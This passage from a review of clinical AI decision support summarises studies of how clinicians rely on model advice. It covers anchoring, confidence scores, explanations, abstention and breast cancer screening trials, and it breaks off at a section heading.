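Clinicians can also rely too little on a model. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions with advice from an AI. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement.

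Küper and colleagues looked separately at how far clinicians relied on the AI and on themselves. The distinction matters because a clinician who never changes an answer resists all wrong advice but gains nothing from right advice. Clinicians in general show no single tendency to accept or reject a model's advice. Among the ear specialists and residents, those who were initially wrong switched to the model's answer at least 84% of the time when it was right. In the four datasets where Campagner and colleagues found no complementarity, by contrast, clinicians usually kept their own wrong answer.

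Much of the difference between those two studies may be because the dermatologists were doing their usual work, while the nurses were judging diagnoses outside their usual role. People who know a task well have more reason to keep their own answer, but they may also keep it when they shouldn't.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality. On average, the predictions did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

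The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and mistakenly treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. In an invented example, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9.

- If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should become 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and gets only 43%.
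- If the AI reacted mostly to the same shadow as the radiologist, its prediction might add a ratio of only 1.5. The probability should then be 27%, and 43% is too high.

The same adjustment can therefore be too small for one patient and too large for another. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the adjustments that are too small but worsen those that are too large.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely best to give it to a radiologist with AI advice. This is an argument for basing deferral rules on how clinicians actually use predictions. A clinician may use a prediction so badly that assigning each case to the clinician or the model alone works better, even though the extra information should in theory do no harm. The conclusion holds for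 radiologists who behave as these did, and better training or a different way of presenting the predictions might change it.

Distrust of machines could explain why clinicians give a model's advice too little weight, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Gaube, Suresh, Raue and their co-workers, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI advice, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under either label.

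*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they followed advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human. If the source hardly matters, some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general tendency to follow advice, which would remain if a human adviser replaced the model.

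### Whether advice helps overall

Whether a model's advice appears to help clinicians depends on what researchers compare the advised clinician with. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of the 140 studies in their review reported positive results, mostly from comparisons with clinicians working alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can't show complementarity, which means that the clinician and AI together do better than either alone.

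Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended mainly on which was more accurate. Combining the two tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets show the same pattern.

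This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice. It is awkward for hospitals, because a model can help clinicians most when it outperforms them, but leaving the final decision to clinicians then wastes part of its advantage.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, found that access to the model barely raised physicians' scores, although the model alone scored far higher. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and even an 8-point gain is well short of the gap between the physicians and the model. Some of that gap may be due to prompting, because the researchers designed the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own.

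The other Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had a very different result. Its 58 physicians completed up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. Both groups had received AI training, so the trial measures the effect of access to a model and does not test the abstract's conclusion that AI education is critical. The physicians without a model scored much lower than those in the American study, which left more room for improvement. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

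Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and found that clinicians using a model did not always perform better than the model alone. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have certified for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports their accuracy before and after they used either the software or conventional search tools.

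| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis right, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians who looked things up in the usual way improved by 11 points, as much as those who used the software, though they took more than twice as long. Without this second group, the improvement would have seemed to come from the software. Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. Physicians would match its accuracy if they simply adopted its answers, and the researchers did report substantial over-reliance, but the averages alone can't prove that physicians did this.

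The average confidence of physicians who used the software also rose, from 39% to 57%, which was still far above their accuracy. With only three cases and about 120 diagnoses in each group, the trial could have missed a difference in accuracy of 10 percentage points in either direction. The evidence that the software saved time is stronger. A hospital with too few physicians could benefit from the same accuracy in half the time, as long as the physicians don't treat their greater confidence as a sign that they are right.

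Advice has helped most clearly in colonoscopy. Sánchez reviews two randomised trials in which polyp-marking software raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one of 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer. An endoscopist can check a marker by looking at the spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again. This may explain why advice has been more useful for detection than for open-ended diagnosis.

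Even when advice helps on balance, it introduces some errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, the junior physicians' most common mistake fell from 88 readings to 21. But 33 of their 800 readings were right without the model and wrong with it, mostly in cases where the report was ambiguous or the categories overlapped. A hospital could keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm by identifying such borderline cases in advance and having physicians classify them without the model.

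### Planted errors, written cases and low stakes

In most experiments on wrong advice, researchers planted the errors, often in a third to a half of the cases. This lets them study errors with a few dozen participants, but it can exaggerate the harm. A model's natural errors tend to occur in difficult cases, which clinicians may also misdiagnose, whereas researchers can plant an error in a case that nearly every clinician would have diagnosed correctly.

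Suppose clinicians working alone are right about 80% of the patients chosen for planted errors, but only 40% of the patients the model gets wrong on its own. If they always follow the wrong advice, their accuracy on these patients falls by 80 percentage points in the experiment and 40 in practice. The woman with myasthenia gravis probably belongs in the easier group, since her antibodies pointed to the diagnosis.

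Experiments with high error rates may underestimate how often clinicians miss a model's mistakes in practice. Participants who keep meeting errors have a reason to stay alert, while a clinician whose model has been right for weeks may stop checking. Hospitals with accurate models most need to know how often clinicians catch rare mistakes, but experiments with frequent errors can't measure this. Researchers would need a great many cases to measure it for a mistake that occurs once in 200 patients.

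Clinicians working from written cases also lack some of their usual ways of guarding against bad advice. On a ward, a physician who doubts a suggested diagnosis can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. Clinicians may also accept part of a recommendation or postpone the decision, as Choudhury and colleagues note, but participants in their study could only accept or reject the advice. However, participants in experiments rarely face interruptions or a full waiting room, which would leave them less time to check.

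Finally, participants' mistakes harmed no patients. The nurses and physicians in the 21-case study lost 10 points for a wrong answer, and the physicians who treated the invented disease faced no penalty. In practice, fear of harming someone might make clinicians more careful, and fear of blame might push them towards whichever choice is easier to defend. In the simulated encounters of the hallucination study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians did not find more errors when the clinical stakes were higher, but those stakes were also fictional.

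## How the advice is presented: order, explanations and abstention

Even if a hospital can't change a model it buys, it can often change how the model's advice appears on screen. It can show the advice before or after clinicians form their own opinion, add a confidence score or an explanation, or withhold advice that is probably wrong. Each choice can affect how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice.

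### Who goes first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or figure one meets. A radiologist who sees the model's answer first may read the scan in its light, while one who has already written down an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers measure how far advice moves someone by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

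Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the model's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a model's estimate on the screen. The model's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving the model this much weight is not necessarily a mistake, because the best guess from two independent and equally accurate estimates is their average, and a more accurate model deserves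 more than half the weight. The experts became more accurate overall, although they abandoned correct first estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%.

Every expert in that study worked alone first, so it can't show whether order matters. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied the order for 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional reading. The first group reported 71% of the findings the model had flagged, and the second group reported 65%.

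The flag strongly affected what radiologists reported. It appeared when the model's confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold had nearly the same evidence. Radiologists who saw the model's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the other group.

Once radiologists had recorded a reading, they revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the model. Recording a reading first therefore kept them from following some wrong advice, but also some right advice. Because the model was more accurate than they were, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate (91% and 90%, against 94% for the model alone).

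Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of when clinicians consult a language model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The 27 in the model-first group could use the system from the start. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered with conventional resources such as Google, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

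| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then clinician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The model-first and clinician-first groups both did better than physicians without the model, but the 3-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect care, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Physicians in the clinician-first group improved those parts in 52 cases after consulting the model and made them worse in 12.

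The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers, so part of that group's gain may come from reviewing the case a second time. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the earlier GPT-4 experiment, in which access to the model barely helped, and credit their workflow for the improvement. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment, so greater familiarity could also explain some of the improvement.

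Putting the clinician first also created a second kind of anchoring, because the model was given the clinician's answers, although it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of model-first cases. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on data from this trial and found that giving it the clinician's reasoning raised the share of its answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%.

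The trial therefore did not compare two independent opinions. A hospital could arrange this by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded one, so neither answer could influence the other. The veterinary study suggests that clinicians might then stick to wrong answers that the model could have corrected.

### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence score can help clinicians decide which advice to follow, but many models are overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to correct for overconfidence with practice. In each of 50 rounds, 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence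 score could help participants judge the answer. The AI was right half the time.

| Confidence scores | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe what participants learned with the equation

log-odds of the AI being right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

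where b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. A stated confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so b alone determines how people read it. At the start, participants took 50% to mean about 65%. By the end, those whose AI was overconfident had a b of −1.9, so they took it to mean about 13%. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

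The equation has the same form as Platt scaling, described earlier, so participants were learning to do roughly the same correction in their heads. Practice, like Platt scaling, helps only if right and wrong answers get different scores. In this experiment the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, and someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. But practice would not teach a radiologist to use confidence to tell Gemma-4-12B's right reports of a brain abnormality from its wrong ones, because its average confidence was practically the same for both.

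Clinicians would also have less feedback to learn from than the participants in the experiment. They may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. They would also see fewer errors. A participant saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds, whereas a clinician whose model is right 95% of the time would see two or three in 50 patients. Even immediate feedback doesn't guarantee learning. The physicians who treated an invented disease saw 60 outcomes and still believed in the AI's worthless labels.

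Clinicians can examine the patient and form their own view, an advantage participants did not have with the dots. The experiment doesn't show whether this would make the model's confidence easier or harder to learn. A hospital would be safer correcting the confidence scores before displaying them. It could also let clinicians practise on past cases with known diagnoses, which would give them the immediate feedback that ordinary work lacks.

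### Explaining the answer

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check the model's reasoning, but this works only if explanations of wrong answers are less convincing than explanations of right ones. If both are equally convincing, explanations make people follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI's diagnosis of a skin image in one of four formats: with only a confidence score, with a heat map of the areas that mattered most, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title.

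The lay people each judged whether 12 images showed melanomas or harmless moles. The AI classified 10 of them correctly. The lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
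| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4V wrote an explanation for whatever diagnosis the AI gave. When the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, for example, the explanation referred to a mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a recognised warning sign. A lay reader has little way of knowing how much asymmetry is normal.

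The written explanations still did better overall than the plain diagnosis because the AI was usually right. If the effects stay the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanations do better whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and it leaves out confidence. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people with written explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

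The physicians had a harder task because they typed in up to three diagnoses for each image, with hundreds of skin diseases to choose from. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, attributes this to clinical experience, which lets physicians check an explanation against what they already know.

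The evidence for that resilience is weaker than it looks. Physicians who diagnose only one image in nine correctly have little accuracy to lose to wrong advice. They also left much of the good advice unused. The AI diagnosed 79% of the images correctly, but the physicians' lists of three diagnoses included the right one for only about 60%, so in roughly a fifth of cases they left out a correct diagnosis shown on the screen.

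Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential", meaning never right when the AI was wrong. This supports a role for expertise, but each participant saw only two or three wrong diagnoses, and someone who would have missed those diseases without advice also counts as deferential.

Physicians gained most from the plain diagnosis (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), although the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But final accuracy was about the same in either order.

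Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists and worsened those of 20.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit among 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without a model. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was also right.

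| | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no model | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they accepted more of the right advice, and partly because GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it disappeared in cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. With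 only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, differences in skill between the groups could also account for some of the result.

The ranked list performed poorly, even though offering several possible diagnoses seems cautious. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others. The conformal prediction lists described earlier could have the same effect when they omit the true diagnosis.

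### Withholding the answer

If neither confidence scores nor explanations reliably expose wrong advice, a hospital can try to withhold that advice through selective prediction. The deferral rules described earlier assume that when the model abstains, clinicians decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption at the University of Michigan with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

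The cases came from 45 patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The model covered pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. Some patients have more than one of these, so each case required separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the diagnoses.

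1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, which provided the baseline.
2. The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to one of two versions of a model that scored each of the three causes from 0 to 100.
3. Both groups treated six more patients. For three of them, the model was usually wrong about at least one cause.
4. One group (125 clinicians) saw every score. The other (134 clinicians) saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were usually wrong, and saw the remaining scores as normal.

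After the three cases without AI and before seeing any of the model's scores, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction that the disease was absent. They did this by selecting the statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

The table shows the results for the decisions the model usually got wrong. A false negative here is a patient who needed a treatment and did not get it.

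| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong scores had caused, but it did not prevent missed treatments. Clinicians left about as many patients untreated when the model deferred as when it displayed a misleadingly low score. The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in accuracy, between 62% and 55%, was not significant.

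Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible causes. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may attribute the patient's breathlessness to heart failure and give diuretics without considering antibiotics. The experiment can't separate these causes. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

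The team compared subgroups without testing for statistical significance, because the groups were too small. False negatives rose by about the same amount among physicians (11 percentage points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). Prior experience seemed to matter more. False negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Experienced users may have learned what it means when a model abstains, as Li and Steyvers' participants learned to interpret a model's confidence. But they were also older and more often physicians, and either difference could explain the result.

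The finding on missed treatments also depends on the outcome considered. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely when wrong scores were withheld. It was 53% with those scores shown, 62% with them withheld and 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for undertreatment therefore comes from the treatment decisions, which matter more to patients but were not the main outcome.

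The study's design has other limits. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about nine in ten withheld scores were wrong. A real system would not have the diagnoses, so it would withhold more good advice and let more bad advice through. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. The cases were also written, so no patient went untreated because of a clinician's decision.

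Even so, withholding was the best of the three arrangements in this experiment. Where the model was usually right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% with deferrals. The model was usually right on 107 of its 135 scores and usually wrong on the other 28. Weighting the results by these counts gives overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferrals.

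A simulation based on past clinician readings would have overestimated the gain in accuracy. On the 28 deferred decisions, clinicians were 62% accurate without AI but only 55% accurate after a deferral. The simulation would have used the 62% figure and predicted an overall accuracy of nearly 79%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points over clinicians alone instead of the actual 4.1. More seriously, it would have predicted that 31% of the patients who needed treatment would miss it on the deferred decisions, when 42% did.

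CoDoC was evaluated in this kind of simulation, so it could also help less in practice than reported. The size of the error may differ, because a radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram has no other scores from the model to draw attention away from it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of wildlife images in which the model showed either all of its output or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in that study.

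A hospital can measure how the deferral message affects clinicians before it relies on a deferral rule. In a pilot, it could show clinicians the message for a random half of the deferred cases and present the other half as ordinary cases without model output. If clinicians miss more disease when they see the message, the hospital could ask them to record their decision before the message appears.

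## Evidence from breast cancer screening programmes

Most of the experiments on advice and abstention used written cases and at most a few hundred clinicians. Breast cancer screening offers evidence from hundreds of thousands of real examinations. This evidence also covers most ways of sharing the decision between a model and radiologists, from a model that only advises to one that clears women by itself.

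Screening is easier to study than most of medicine. A programme invites every woman in an age group, so a trial can enrol tens of thousands within two years. Trials need numbers this large because screening finds cancer in only about six to eight women per 1,000. Every examination requires the same decision about whether to recall the woman for further tests. In most European programmes, two readers make this decision separately and record their answers. Most of the women return for screening two or three years later, which helps to establish who was right.

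Follow-up also reveals interval cancers, which are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening missed them and before the next one is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, so a rise in their number would be a serious warning about any new way of reading mammograms.

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The system's sensitivity was 91% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening, and 54% when they added interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening, up to 39 months later. Sensitivities can therefore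 be compared within a study but rarely between studies.

### When radiologists still read everything

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a 2026 Johns Hopkins Medicine study of how single-reader screening changed after radiologists began using Transpara, software that marks suspicious areas and assigns each examination a risk category. The researchers compared 21,630 examinations from before the change with 24,520 from after it. The recall rate went from 12.3% to 12.8%, and the number of cancers found went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 women. Neither difference was statistically significant.

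This is weak evidence that the software doesn't help. The number of cancers implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more detected per 1,000 women, so the study could easily have missed a gain of one per 1,000.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found a gain of that size in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara, whose chief technology officer is a co-author. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the model rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

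After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in that group had cancer.

The adjustment matters because some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to another viewer for the rest, so the two groups of women differed. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the software. Before this adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it.

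More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. PRAIM had no figures yet for interval cancers, so it can't show how many of the additional cancers would have harmed the women.

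### When the score sets the number of readers

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, a model's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the radiologists could see the areas the model had marked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the follow-up results.

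| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to substantially more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval was just below the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading met the criterion, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

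Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI and found 29% more cancers. The published sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably have come to light after the two-year follow-up or never. Women whose cancers would have come to light later gained time, while the others had treatment they did not need. Another screening round would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it would find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had merely found them earlier.

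MASAI covered one screening round. AJMC (2026) lists this as a limitation and notes that results could differ with less experienced radiologists. The trial changed both the number of readers and the marks they saw, so it can't show how much each contributed. A radiologist still read every examination, and the researchers say their results do not support replacing health professionals.

### When the model replaces the second reader

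Warren, Venton and colleagues (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026) tested Google's system in place of the second reader in NHS double reading, including the arbitration that follows. Their study and Kelly and colleagues' are both part of the AIMS research programme, and both have Google employees among their authors.

1. The researchers took the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, including the original readers' decisions and 39 months of follow-up.
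2. In the human arm, they kept both readers' decisions. In the AI arm, they replaced the second reader's decision with the model's.
3. They applied each centre's own arbitration rule. One centre arbitrates only disagreements. The other arbitrates every examination that either reader flags.
4. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. In the AI arm they saw the first reader's opinion and the areas the model had marked, but not its scores.

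The table gives the share of women with cancer whom each arm flagged. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
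| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the arm with the model as second reader, the initial readings flagged about a third of the cancers that the programme had found only later. Arbitrators overruled most of these flags, and final accuracy was similar in the two arms.

Altogether, arbitrators overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer. The programme had found 13 of these cancers at that screening, 28 were diagnosed between screenings and 52 were found at the next screening. But arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the model's 3,124 false recalls. Following the model in all of these cases would have caused about 25 false recalls for each additional cancer flagged. Overruling it was therefore the worse choice only if a missed cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a false recall.

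A flag also does not guarantee that further tests will find the cancer. Expert annotators had recorded the location of 84 of the 93 cancers, and in 36 women the model had marked the wrong place. If further tests would have missed those 36 cancers, the number of needless recalls from following the model rises to about 40 per cancer found.

The arbitrators may have known more than the model about some of the cancers they overruled. Three-quarters of these women had earlier mammograms, which the model did not use, and an area that looks unchanged since the last screening is less worrying. The model had also placed more false marks on these images than on those of other women with cancer. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, call for work on trust and on explaining the model's results. More convincing explanations could help arbitrators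 catch some of the 93 cancers, but might also persuade them to accept more of the false recalls, just as written explanations led lay people judging moles to accept more wrong advice.

Kelly and colleagues, whose calculations did not involve real arbitrators, estimated that using the model as second reader would raise the number of cancers flagged before arbitration by 18% to 20%. The increase was smaller in the study by Warren and colleagues, where the number still flagged after arbitration rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

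The clearer benefit is the time saved. Human readings fell by 46%, after accounting for the 8.7% of examinations that the model could not process, which two people would still have to read. Arbitration increased from 3.9% to 9.4% of examinations at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 36% and 44% at the two centres.

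These results come from old records, and the arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect anyone. A much larger British trial will test the arrangement in practice. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites.

A further test can also settle a disagreement between a model and radiologists. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers used a model to identify women at high risk of cancer among those with negative mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among high-risk women who had an additional MRI. Unlike an arbitrator, the scan provides new information about the breast, but a programme has to pay for it and find the scanner time.

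### When the model clears women alone

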